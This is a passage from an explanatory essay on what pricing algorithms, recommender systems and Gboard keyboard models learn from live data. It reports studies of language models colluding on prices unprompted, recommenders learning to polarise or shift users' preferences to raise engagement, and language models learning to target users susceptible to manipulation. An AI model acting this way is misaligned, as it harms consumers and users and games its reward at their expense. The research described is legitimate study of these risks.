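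Simply comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station might adopt it for reasons that also affect its profit margin. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which make a station more likely to adopt but are less likely to reflect local conditions. In an earlier working paper, they estimated that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent, and only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted, but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

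The software had no effect where a station had no competitors, which suggests that it weakened competition elsewhere instead of merely helping stations price better. But the study can't show what the software had learned. Calvano and colleagues point out in a 2023 note that field studies of this kind usually can't identify the mechanism behind higher prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), a shorter article on the same research, Clark and Ershov also discuss coordination through a shared software supplier, which wouldn't require the programs to learn anything about each other.

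### Whether the learning is fast enough

Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed between 400,000 and several million periods to settle. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that, at a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods add less than 0.1 per cent to the total a firm is trying to maximise. During those first periods, the programs choose prices almost entirely at random. They still earn more than the competitive profit, but only because most of the 15 prices on offer are above the competitive price. When den Boer and colleagues spread the prices evenly around the competitive price, random pricing earned 22 per cent less than the competitive profit.

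Den Boer and colleagues also explain why the learning is slow. While a rival sets its prices at random, it isn't responding to anything, so an algorithm can't learn how it responds. In the two-price market, with faster-fading exploration, strategies that punish a price cut couldn't be stable before period 6,633, and those that also return to high prices couldn't be stable before period 12,308. About 57 per cent of the runs never settled on a matching pair of such strategies. They also constructed two strategies that produce the same fall and recovery after a forced cut but aren't best responses to each other, so the forced-cut test is weaker evidence of stable collusion than it first appears. The published version of *Artificial Collusion*, in *Management Science*, adds that both firms must start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which suggests that they would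 need an explicit cartel agreement.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2020. They argued that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train programs in simulation first, although a program trained against one rival has to adapt to another. In a 2023 note, they answered criticism from Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who had found high prices even where collusion couldn't be an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues attributed those prices to a method of exploration that starts every value estimate too high. They also cited work by Frick on actor-critic algorithms, which learn a pricing rule and an estimate of its value together. These algorithms learned to collude much faster than Q-learning, still without supervision.

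The petrol data are inconclusive. At one price change an hour, 400,000 periods would take about 45 years, yet Assad and colleagues reported higher margins in 2020, three years after the software became widely available. Either the stations' software learned by a faster method than updating a table one entry at a time, or margins rose for some other reason. Den Boer and colleagues make a strong case that plain Q-learning isn't a threat in most markets, but their argument applies less to commercial software, whose makers rarely disclose how it works.

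It can also be harder for an outsider to see what a faster-learning program could know, because such programs often replace the table with a function that adjusts many estimates at once, usually a neural network. Calvano and colleagues chose tables partly because these methods involve arbitrary design choices and resemble black boxes.

### Language models as sellers

A general language model has no such limit on what it can know about rivals. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Each model could also leave notes on its plans and insights for the next period, which gave it an external memory.

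Calvano and colleagues' programs had to learn through hundreds of thousands of trials that a price cut provokes a response. A language model has learned about price wars from its training text before it sets its first price. That text also covers managers, auditors and competition law, so it doesn't need to learn about them from the market. Because the model's input is text, a firm can add a supervisor's emails without changing the design.

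Follow-up work has studied other markets. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) covers firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) covers markets where sellers run different language models. In such markets an inspector can still test how a model sets its prices, but can tell almost nothing from its parameter count about what it knows of people.

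### A limit that an inspector can read

To work out what a table-based program can learn, an inspector needs only the variables that define its state, the number of values each can take and the update rule, and doesn't have to probe the program for hidden knowledge. If the state contains only two past prices, the program has nowhere to record who works in the office, however much live data it receives. The inspection needs repeating only when someone changes the design, whereas a test of behaviour can go out of date with every update. This assumes the table stays the same size, but some recommender systems add a row for each new user.

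A regulator could also forbid programs from including past prices in their state. As *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) explains, programs need those prices to detect and punish a rival's price cut. A ban would remove this response to rivals, though high prices might persist for a while. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that programs without memory reach the competitive price, but very slowly.

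Reading a program's design shows what it can't contain, but doesn't predict its prices, which varied from run to run in experiments by Calvano and colleagues. They suggest that competition agencies and courts predict prices by obtaining a firm's algorithm and running it in a simulation of the firm's industry.

The table grows quickly as sellers or remembered periods are added. With 15 prices and a memory of one period, it has 3,375 entries for two sellers, about 50,000 for three and about 760,000 for four. Remembering two periods with two sellers also takes about 760,000. Each entry needs many visits, so learning is slower with a larger table. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four, partly for this reason and partly because collusion is harder among more firms.

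Slow learning reduces a program's gain from collusion, which is good for customers, but it also makes the program worse at ordinary pricing. Den Boer and colleagues found that a simple alternative pricing rule outperformed Q-learning. A firm seeking higher profits would therefore have a reason to replace the Q-learning table with something faster and harder to inspect, and an inspector who relied on the table's size would have to notice the replacement.

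## Recommender systems trained continuously on clicks

A recommender system chooses which videos, products or articles to show each person. Like the pricing programs, it usually stores what it learns in a table, but this table grows because the system adds a row for each new user and item. Each row, called an embedding, is a list of numbers that training adjusts to help predict what people will click on. Developers don't decide what any of the numbers mean, so a recommender for films could end up holding information about its users that has no obvious connection with films.

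### One number per user

Suppose four people each see the same four videos, and the system gives every person and every video a single number. It records a click as +1 and an ignored video as −1. It predicts each response by multiplying the person's number by the video's number, and training adjusts these numbers to minimise the total squared error.

| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 | Learned number |
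|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Cleo | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Dev | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Learned number | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | |

To find these numbers, the system can start by giving video 1 the number 1 and the other videos 0. The best number for each person is then their result on video 1, which is +1 for Ana and Ben and −1 for Cleo and Dev. With those numbers fixed, the best number for each video is the average, over the four people, of their result times their number. Video 1 stays at +1, and videos 3 and 4 get −1. Video 2 gets (1 − 1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0, because Ana and Dev clicked on it but Ben and Cleo didn't. Another round changes nothing, and the total squared error is 4, compared with 16 if every prediction were 0.

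Now suppose that Ana and Ben work nights, while Cleo and Dev work days. The system has no data on working hours and no descriptions of the videos, yet the one number it holds for each person separates the night workers from the day workers. Someone who knew only Ana's and Cleo's hours could use the numbers to guess Ben's and Dev's correctly.

If training continues, the numbers also change as people's lives change. Say Dev starts working nights and begins clicking on video 1. The system predicted −1 and observed +1, an error of 2. If each update moves Dev's number by a tenth of the error times the video's number, the first click takes it from −1 to −0.8. Seven clicks take it past zero if the video's number stays fixed.

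This works only because working hours affect what these people click on. With one number per person, the system also keeps only the pattern that explains the most clicks, while real systems keep many more patterns.

### A table that changes every minute

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender of this kind that ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, built for commercial use. When a user clicks on something, a program matches the click with the stored details of the recommendation that prompted it, even if the user took several days to decide, and turns the pair into a training example. A training server then adjusts the rows involved and, about once a minute, copies the changed rows to the servers that answer users. The neural network that combines the rows into predictions changes much more slowly, so ByteDance copied it only once a day, when traffic was low.

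These models typically took up several terabytes, and one of them had about 1,000 embedding tables. To estimate network traffic, Liu and colleagues assume that each row holds 1,024 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes. That is about 37 times the space needed to store the finished pricing strategy in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

Other recommenders saved memory by letting several users or items share a row. In a test on public film ratings, this reduced the number of distinct user IDs by almost 8 per cent and made predictions worse. Monolith gives each ID its own row, so one person's clicks no longer change another's row. It leaves out IDs that appear only a few times and deletes rows that have been inactive for a set period. These rules save memory based on how often an ID appears, regardless of what information its row contains.

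Liu and colleagues found that frequent updating improved predictions, which they measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click. On a public set of advertising data, updating every 30 minutes gave an AUC of 79.8 per cent, compared with 79.4 per cent without online training. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by between 14 and 18 per cent on each of seven days. A company with results like these has little reason to stop updating its recommender. An inspector could still learn the number and width of the rows from the design, but could tell almost nothing about their contents, which may have changed in the past minute.

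### What behaviour gives away

The neat link between clicks and a private fact in the four-person example is an assumption. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, measured such links in 58,466 American volunteers who shared their Facebook Likes. They built a table of users and Likes, with 1 for each Like and 0 elsewhere, and compressed it to 100 numbers per user with a method closely related to the one in the example. They then fitted simple statistical models to predict personal attributes from these numbers, and tested the models on users whose data hadn't been used to fit them.

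Given one African American and one white user, the model correctly identified which was which in 95 per cent of cases. The figure was 93 per cent for men and women, 88 per cent for gay and heterosexual men, 85 per cent for Democrats and Republicans, 82 per cent for Christians and Muslims, and 75 per cent for lesbian and heterosexual women. The model was least accurate at predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21, at 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

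These figures are AUC scores for pairs of people, so 88 per cent doesn't mean that the model labelled 88 per cent of men correctly. Only 4.3 per cent of the men counted as gay in the data, so a model that had learned nothing and called every man heterosexual would be right almost 96 per cent of the time.

Few of the predictions relied on obvious clues. Fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model used popular but only weakly informative pages, such as Britney Spears's. Liking a page about curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Deleting records that mention a sensitive subject would therefore have removed little of the information. Yudkowsky objects to excluding a topic by name for this reason.

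Kosinski and colleagues set out to predict these attributes. A recommender is trained only to predict choices, so its embeddings are a better test of what a system learns by accident. In *LEGO*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained three widely used recommenders on a million film ratings from about 6,000 people. They then trained a classifier to predict gender from the user embeddings, a knowledge probe like the one described for the factory camera. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for men and for women, was 71 to 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With 100,000 ratings from about 1,000 people, it was 63 to 66 per cent. This fits the idea that more behaviour reveals more about people, although the two datasets differ in users as well as size.

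Other embeddings revealed less. In *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024), balanced accuracy averaged 59 per cent across attributes. Yu and colleagues also used data from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou that included encrypted features of each user. Probes for the first feature scored only 13 to 15 per cent, and no removal method lowered that score by two points, so these embeddings may never have held much about it.

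Some recommenders now also represent items with embeddings from language models. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) reports that someone who obtains these embeddings can often work out which items they stand for, which can help re-identify users. The embeddings also bring in information from the language model's training text, which the recommender didn't have to learn from clicks.

### Removing an attribute

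Yu and colleagues point out that the usual response to unwanted knowledge, deleting the data behind it and retraining, fails here because gender was never in the training data. A recommender trained from scratch on the same ratings would learn it again.

Researchers therefore alter the embeddings. Yu and colleagues' method, LEGO, trains a small network to predict an attribute from the embeddings. It then shifts them to reduce the estimated mutual information between them and the attribute, keeping them within a set distance of their original values. It does this separately for each attribute and blends the results into one set of embeddings. The researchers compared LEGO with three other methods on three datasets. To measure any loss of recommendation quality, they tested how well the recommender still placed the right items near the top of a list of ten.

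| Method | How it hides attributes | Average fall in probe accuracy | Average fall in ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP | Adds random noise to the embeddings | 13% | 48% |
| AdvX | Trains the recommender against a network that guesses the attributes | 18% | 30% |
| D2DFR | Makes the embeddings of different groups similarly distributed | 21% | 6% |
| LEGO | Reduces mutual information, then blends the results | 24% | 3% |

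On the million ratings, using LEGO to remove gender alone reduced the probe's balanced accuracy to between 47 and 53 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Removing gender, age and occupation together worked less well. For one recommender, the combined score fell only from 51 to 42 per cent. Random noise lowered it to 33 per cent but also destroyed about three quarters of the ranking quality. Developers have also used noise in phone keyboards to set formal limits on what the system can learn about one person.

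Information about personal attributes also survives outside the embeddings. *RAID* (2025) notes that an attacker can infer these attributes from the recommendations a person receives. The original ratings remain too, and *AttriGuard* (2018) describes how a provider can train a classifier to predict gender directly from them, using people who have made both their ratings and their gender public.

LEGO's tests used fixed datasets, so they don't show how long removal lasts in a system like Monolith. The four-person example suggests it may not last long. If engineers reset everyone's number to zero but left the videos' numbers alone, seven clicks on video 1 would bring Ana back to 0.52, and ignoring it seven times would take Cleo to −0.52. The night and day workers would again be easy to tell apart. Engineers would have to repeat the removal as often as the system learned, or build it into the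 training objective.

### When recommendations change the users

A recommender partly determines its own training data, because people can click only on what it shows them. *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) describes how a provider could exploit this by asking people to rate items that quickly reveal a private attribute, without making the recommendations worse. A feedback loop requires no such intent, because the system's recommendations change what people do and it then trains on the changed behaviour.

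This loop can cause what *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. Such a change isn't always bad; a good collision warning, for example, changes how people drive. But a recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score either by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. It might drive away people whose tastes are hard to guess, or shift the tastes of those who stay.

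One apparent safeguard is to reward a system only for immediate results, as when the pricing program is rewarded for a single hour's profit. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more now, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next round. A program trained only on the current round should defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way did.

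The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate. A copy that always cooperates scores 0 per round, while one that always defects scores −0.5, so selection favoured patient copies, although none was trained to be patient. Q-learning sometimes failed even without this selection, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. A short-sighted objective is therefore weaker protection than it appears. A company that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the most engagement is also selecting between copies.

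In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked the top story. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions, but also larger changes in users' interests and in who used the site. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated. However, among recommenders less than 60 per cent accurate, those trained this way caused less change than ordinary ones, so only fairly capable recommenders seem to have benefited from such changes.

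A remedy called context swapping moves each copy to a different environment at every step so that it can't profit from its own earlier influence. It almost eliminated cooperation in the simple game, except in some small populations, but it didn't work well on the news site.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. They call it user tampering when such a system changes people's opinions or preferences because doing so will increase later clicks. They argue that a recommendation can affect a user's opinion, which affects later clicks, which determine the reward. The system can learn to use this effect even if none of its variables represents the opinion. In their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it recommends something it wouldn't have learned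 to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with Q-learning, the method the pricing programs used. The recommender made 30 political recommendations to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. It recorded only six counts: how often it had shown each source and how often the user had clicked on it. After seeing articles from the opposing side, users became more likely to click on articles from their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies of polarisation on social media.

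The program learned to try out sources first to find out which way a user leaned, then show mostly articles from the opposing side, and in roughly the second half show articles the user now agreed with more strongly. One of the simulated left-wing users started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing the right-wing article therefore reduced expected clicks by 0.3. If 15 left-wing articles followed, the program still gained clicks overall as long as the right-wing article raised the chance of a click on each by more than 2 percentage points.

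The program treated centrists differently because it couldn't polarise them, and it used the same three stages on types of user that weren't in its training. A simpler policy, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Manipulation was therefore hardly necessary for good results, but repeated training kept producing it.

### Predicting and penalising the change

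In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a test that developers could run before releasing a recommender. A model trained on logs of what people saw and chose estimates each person's preferences and how these change. It then simulates how the same people would respond to a new recommender. The model needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but it learns from the logs how preferences change.

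To identify suspicious changes, researchers compare people's preferences after using a recommender with their original preferences and with those they would have developed if recommendations were random. Neither is a perfect baseline, since people have good reasons to change their minds. A recommender that shifts preferences far from both is worth inspecting more closely.

In simulated tests, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. On users' original preferences, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the other scored 1.99. Carroll and colleagues then retrained the long-term recommender with both baselines included in its objective. Its score on original preferences rose to 6.21, while its engagement fell by about 30 per cent, to 5.28. A recommender trained only against the learned model of users,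 not the simulated users themselves, did almost as well.

This check requires a more detailed world model than click prediction needs, because it must describe how people's preferences develop. Developers can use that model only for training and testing and keep it out of the released system, but a recommender trained against it may still learn some of what it contains.

### Evidence from live platforms

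All of these findings about shifting users come from simulations, whose designers decided how users would respond. Krueger and colleagues built the shift into their simulated news site, and Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into their simulation. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which users with certain preferences behaved more predictably, so a long-term recommender could perform better by shifting users towards those preferences. The simulations show that common training methods can exploit such an opportunity when it exists, but not how often it exists on real platforms.

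Evidence from real users supports parts of the mechanism by which a recommender could learn to change people's preferences. Kosinski and colleagues measured real people's Likes, and the live test of Monolith showed that constant updating improves predictions about real customers. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes to what people saw online altered their behaviour, mood or beliefs. They also report that YouTube and Meta have led work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, with significant gains in real use. Evidence is lacking that a live recommender has learned to change people's preferences because doing so increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Language models trained on feedback from simulated users have learned to target those susceptible to manipulation.

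### Knowledge of people or of their choices

On one reading, none of this broadens what a recommender knows. Its task is to predict people's choices, and it holds information about them only because that information helped with the task. Ana's number is a summary of her clicks. It becomes a fact about her working hours only when someone who already knows a few people's hours labels it that way. More clicks then deepen the system's knowledge of the one subject it was built for, as more pictures of castings would make the factory camera better at finding cracks.

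On the other reading, the domain is the one the developers stated. If that domain is films, a user's gender, politics or working hours lie outside it. A small set of labelled users is enough to make this information usable. Kasirzadeh and Evans's program needed no labels and learned from six counts to treat left-wing and right-wing users in opposite ways.

The removal experiments give some support to this second reading. If recommenders needed to represent gender in order to predict choices, removing it should have made them much worse, but LEGO lowered ranking quality by about 3 per cent on average. The support is limited because the altered embeddings may still encode tastes associated with gender in a form the probe doesn't detect.

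The second reading is more relevant to safety because the argument from narrowness concerns what information a system could use, not how the system acquired it. A recommender that learns from clicks shouldn't be counted as lacking information about people, though it may lack information about its operators. Its data describe what users watch and buy, and contain little about which engineers review a new version or what would make them withdraw it. Employees who use the product appear in the data like other users, and an engineer's data might well reveal that she works nights. Her data would reveal how she supervises the system only if her supervision affected what she clicked on, or if the company began to feed her decisions into the training data.

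## Phone keyboards updated from what people type

The language model in a phone keyboard learns from the messages people write, which are more private than the data a recommender uses. One model serves everyone who types in the same language and region, whereas a recommender keeps a separate row of numbers for each user. Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, uses these models to suggest the next word, correct mistakes and work out which word someone meant by a swipe across the keys. Google's engineers also publish a numerical limit on what a model can learn about any one person.

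The models are small, partly because the keyboard should visibly respond to a key press within about 20 milliseconds (*Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models*, 2019). *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes networks with 2.4 million parameters for a 10,000-word vocabulary and 6.4 million for a 30,000-word vocabulary.

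### How phones train a shared model

Federated learning trains one model on many phones without collecting their text. A server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains its copy on the text stored there and sends back the result. The server averages the results into a new model and repeats the cycle with another group, often thousands of times.

Chen, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words*, give the average as

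new w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the parameters after training on phone k, nₖ for the number of examples on that phone, and n for the total across all phones. Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50. Training on a phone with 30 examples moves it to 0.60, and training on a phone with 10 examples moves it to 0.40. The new value is (30 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.40) ÷ 40, or 0.55.

A phone takes part in training only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. When training ends, engineers test the model and release it, so this is periodic retraining, even though the training runs on phones.

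Keeping the text on the phone doesn't necessarily hide it. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words from Gboard's training updates with high accuracy and often reconstructed whole sentences. Adding noise on the phone didn't stop them. Google can combine federated learning with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of many phones' updates. This protects the updates but doesn't limit what the finished model learns from them.

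### Words that arrive after release

A keyboard can't suggest a word that is missing from its vocabulary, and may "correct" it even when someone has typed it properly. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate network on Gboard users' phones to predict the next letter of missing words. They then generated words from the network, one letter at a time, without seeing what anyone had typed. Training took about 2,000 rounds over four days, with 200 phones contributing to each round.

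The American English network produced "rlly", "tommorow" and the Spanish "quiero", along with a lot of profanity. It also produced "kavanaugh", "khabib" and "cardi", names of people then in the news, which it had learned to spell from live data. Nobody tested whether it had learned anything else about these people, and a network trained on single words could hardly have learned more.

Because the engineers couldn't check the results against private text, they also simulated the method on public Reddit comments. About 91 per cent of the network's 100,000 most frequent words appeared in the comments, and the network found 81 per cent of the 100,000 most common missing words.

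Sun, Kairouz and colleagues later built up popular words letter by letter, without a neural network, in *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (2024). Once the server knows that "COV" is a common beginning, a phone whose owner typed "COVID-19" has only "COVI" to report. It sends a list of 46 possible beginnings, out of about a million, that includes "COVI" only about half the time. One phone's list therefore reveals little, but a common beginning stands out across hundreds of thousands of lists. Among 15 million users of American English, the words found this way, including "afternoonish" and "dragonborn", made up 16.8 per cent of the words typed that were missing from the keyboard's vocabulary.

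Google has since made the process faster. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) report finding 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The earlier method took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. In the new method, a program counts the words, adds random noise to the counts and keeps only words whose noisy count passes a threshold. This keeps words that thousands of people type and almost certainly excludes a word that only one family uses.

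### Secrets in the training text

A model can also learn something that only one person typed. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) calls this unintended memorisation, meaning that a model retains training data that don't help with its task. The researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a network to predict the next character. The network had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole text, but when the researchers typed the sentence up to the third digit of the number, it supplied the other six.

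To measure memorisation, Carlini and colleagues insert a made-up secret, called a canary, into the training data. After training, they compare the probability that the model gives the canary with the probability it gives every other candidate of the same form. The canary's rank is its place in the list, with the most likely candidate first. Its exposure is

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

where |R| is the number of candidates. A random six-digit number has 1,000,000 candidates. If the model ranks it first, its exposure is log₂ 1,000,000 − log₂ 1, or about 19.9 bits, the highest possible score. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10 bits. A model that had never seen the number would place it around the middle of the list, for an exposure of about 1 bit.

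The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates. For nine-digit numbers it is about 30 bits, and Carlini and colleagues tested whether numbers with exposure near that level could be extracted. Their search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. The estimate can exceed the true maximum because it extrapolates from a sample. They also searched models trained on real emails from the energy company Enron and recovered three of ten credit card and social security numbers.

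In one test, exposure rose while the model was still improving and peaked when it performed best on new text, so memorisation didn't come from training for too long. Exposure also jumped each time the canary appeared, then fluctuated and sometimes fell while the model trained on other text. In a system that keeps learning, a secret that someone types once might therefore fade, but an address they type every week would keep reappearing in the training text.

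A large amount of other training text can make a model less likely to memorise a secret. Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries, which are made-up secrets used to test memorisation, into the training data for Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. They trained the model on a billion word sequences. It showed no sign of memorising the rarest canaries, and even one inserted 10,000 times reached only 10 bits of exposure, a measure of memorisation.

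Researchers still use this measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to the fine-tuning of language models, where it can detect slight memorisation even if the model never outputs the secret. But a canary test probes the knowledge of only one trained model, so engineers have to repeat it after each update.

### A limit set before training

Differential privacy sets the limit in advance. It applies to the training procedure, which must include some randomness. Let M be the procedure, D a dataset, D′ the same dataset without one person's data, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets, taken in either order,

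Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without that person's data. If ε is ln 3, including the data makes no result more than three times as likely, so someone who was 50 per cent sure that the data were in the training set could become at most about 75 per cent sure. The δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails. Google sets it at 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

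The zero-concentrated form replaces the two numbers with one, ρ. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and requires that for every order α greater than 1,

D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρ × α

Engineers like this form because they can add the privacy losses of successive steps. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that they can convert the total into ε and δ at the end.

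Given everyone else's data, the value of ρ also limits the trained model to holding, on average, at most 1.44ρ bits about what one person contributed. At a ρ of 0.2, that is about 0.29 bits. A model would have to hold 19.9 bits to always output someone's random six-digit number.

To meet the limit, each phone in Gboard's training shrinks its update if it exceeds a set size, and the server then adds random noise to the sum of the updates. For the models that Xu and colleagues trained, the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation seven times the largest update a phone could send. At least 6,500 phones contributed to each round, so averaging reduced the noise to about a thousandth of the largest update. With noise that small, training can still pick up patterns common to thousands of phones, but one phone's message doesn't stand out.

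Carlini and colleagues tried a similar method on their small network. Without it, the canary's exposure was 31 bits and they could extract the number. At an ε of 0.65, the exposure fell to 1.1 bits, about the same as for a model that had never seen the number, but the network's error on new text rose from 1.17 to 1.69. At an ε of one billion, which is too high to give a useful guarantee, the exposure was still only 2.8 bits and the error was 1.26. A little noise can therefore prevent memorisation in practice, but guaranteeing this requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

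### Google's published figures

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that more than 30 Gboard models had differential privacy guarantees with an ε between 0.994 and 13.69. A lower ε means stronger privacy, and the paper describes 10 as reasonable for machine learning and 1 as strong. By July 2025, every Gboard language model in use that had trained on users' data had a differential privacy guarantee, according to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025).

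The latest figures come from *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). In this system, training no longer happens on the phone. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it, and only programs listed in a public log, running inside sealed server hardware, can decrypt it. Outsiders can inspect those programs and check that they add the noise, whereas users of the old system had to trust Google's server. The new system can also space out each phone's contributions better, which reduces the privacy loss.

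| Gboard model | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish in Spain, 2022 | 0.81 | 8.9 |
| Portuguese in Portugal, 2023 | 1.86 | 13.69 |
| English in the US with secure aggregation, 2023 | 0.25 | 4.49 |
| English, production model that Daly and colleagues used for comparison | 0.641 | about 8.3 |
| English, new system, 2026 | 0.215 | about 4.7 |

The last two values of ε come from the standard conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), which gives slightly higher values than Google's own method. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed as fast with the new English model as with the old one and changed its suggestions no more often. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

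Much of the difference in privacy guarantees between languages comes from the number of users. Xu and colleagues estimated that about 830,000 phones were available for the Portuguese model and 15 million for the English one. With fewer phones, each has to contribute more often, up to eight times in Portugal compared with twice in the US. The strongest guarantee in 2024 was for Brazil, where more than 12,000 phones joined each training round and none contributed more than twice in 2,000 rounds.

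### The cost of repeated releases

Each of these guarantees is narrow. Xu and colleagues state that theirs covers one device in one training run, and doesn't count the privacy lost by trying out different settings. Someone who contributes from two phones has weaker protection. So does someone who contributes to successive models, because the privacy losses add up.

Suppose each release adds 0.2 to the same person's ρ. After ten releases ρ is 2.0, and the standard conversion gives an ε of about 15.6, up from about 4.5 after one release. Adding up the ε values directly would have given about 45, which is one reason engineers track ρ. The table also shows the best chance that someone with all the releases could have of guessing the person's random six-digit number on the first try.

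| Releases | Total ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Highest possible chance of guessing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 1 in 44,000 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 15.6 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 40.3 | about 3 in 4 |

The last column follows from the definition of ρ. With N equally likely candidates, the chance is at most exp(−(√(ln N) − √ρ)²) as long as ρ is below ln N. For a six-digit number, ln N is 13.8, so the guarantee no longer protects the number after 69 releases. These are worst cases, and Carlini and colleagues' canaries suggest that real models reveal far less.

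Training more often can cancel the privacy gained from a better method. If Google trained the new English model every three weeks, and the same phone contributed each time, a privacy-loss bound (ρ) of 0.215 per run would add up to about 3.7 in a year. The older model, at 0.641 every two months, would reach about 3.8. For discovering new words, Van Overveldt and Ramage give a separate bound, an ε of ln 3 per device per week, which could add up to about 57 over a year for a phone that contributed every week.

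### Knowledge about people in general

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can change when one person's data is left out. If a million people start using a new word, leaving one of them out changes almost nothing, so a model can learn the word under a very strict guarantee. In the same way, it can learn how people apologise, what they say when they are in a hurry, or how their wording changes late at night. Under such a guarantee, a recommender could also learn which clicks tend to go with night work, and then infer one user's working hours from her clicks.

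A model can even learn about a particular person if enough other people write about them. Chen and colleagues' network learned names in the news because many people typed them, and the newer method's threshold would also let such names through. The guarantee limits the effect of each person's data, but a fact about someone that appears in a thousand other people's messages doesn't depend on any one contributor.

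The guarantee doesn't cover all of a keyboard's knowledge. Xu and colleagues first trained their models on public web pages, so it excludes whatever those pages contain about people. A phone can also keep private knowledge for its own use. *Now It Sounds Like You* (2023) describes a keyboard that looks up on the phone which words missing from its vocabulary its owner uses most, and adds them to the words it can predict. These words form a small external memory about one person, and noise in the shared model doesn't limit it.

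General knowledge can also pass from a small model to a larger one. Xu and Zhang (2025) describe using Gboard's small models to judge which messages written by a large language model most resemble real typing. Google then gives those messages more weight when it trains the larger model that proofreads text. Each individual's differential privacy guarantee still holds, because further processing of the small model's output cannot weaken it. But the larger model has learned something from live data about how people write, and differential privacy does not limit that kind of learning.

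### When there are only a few operators

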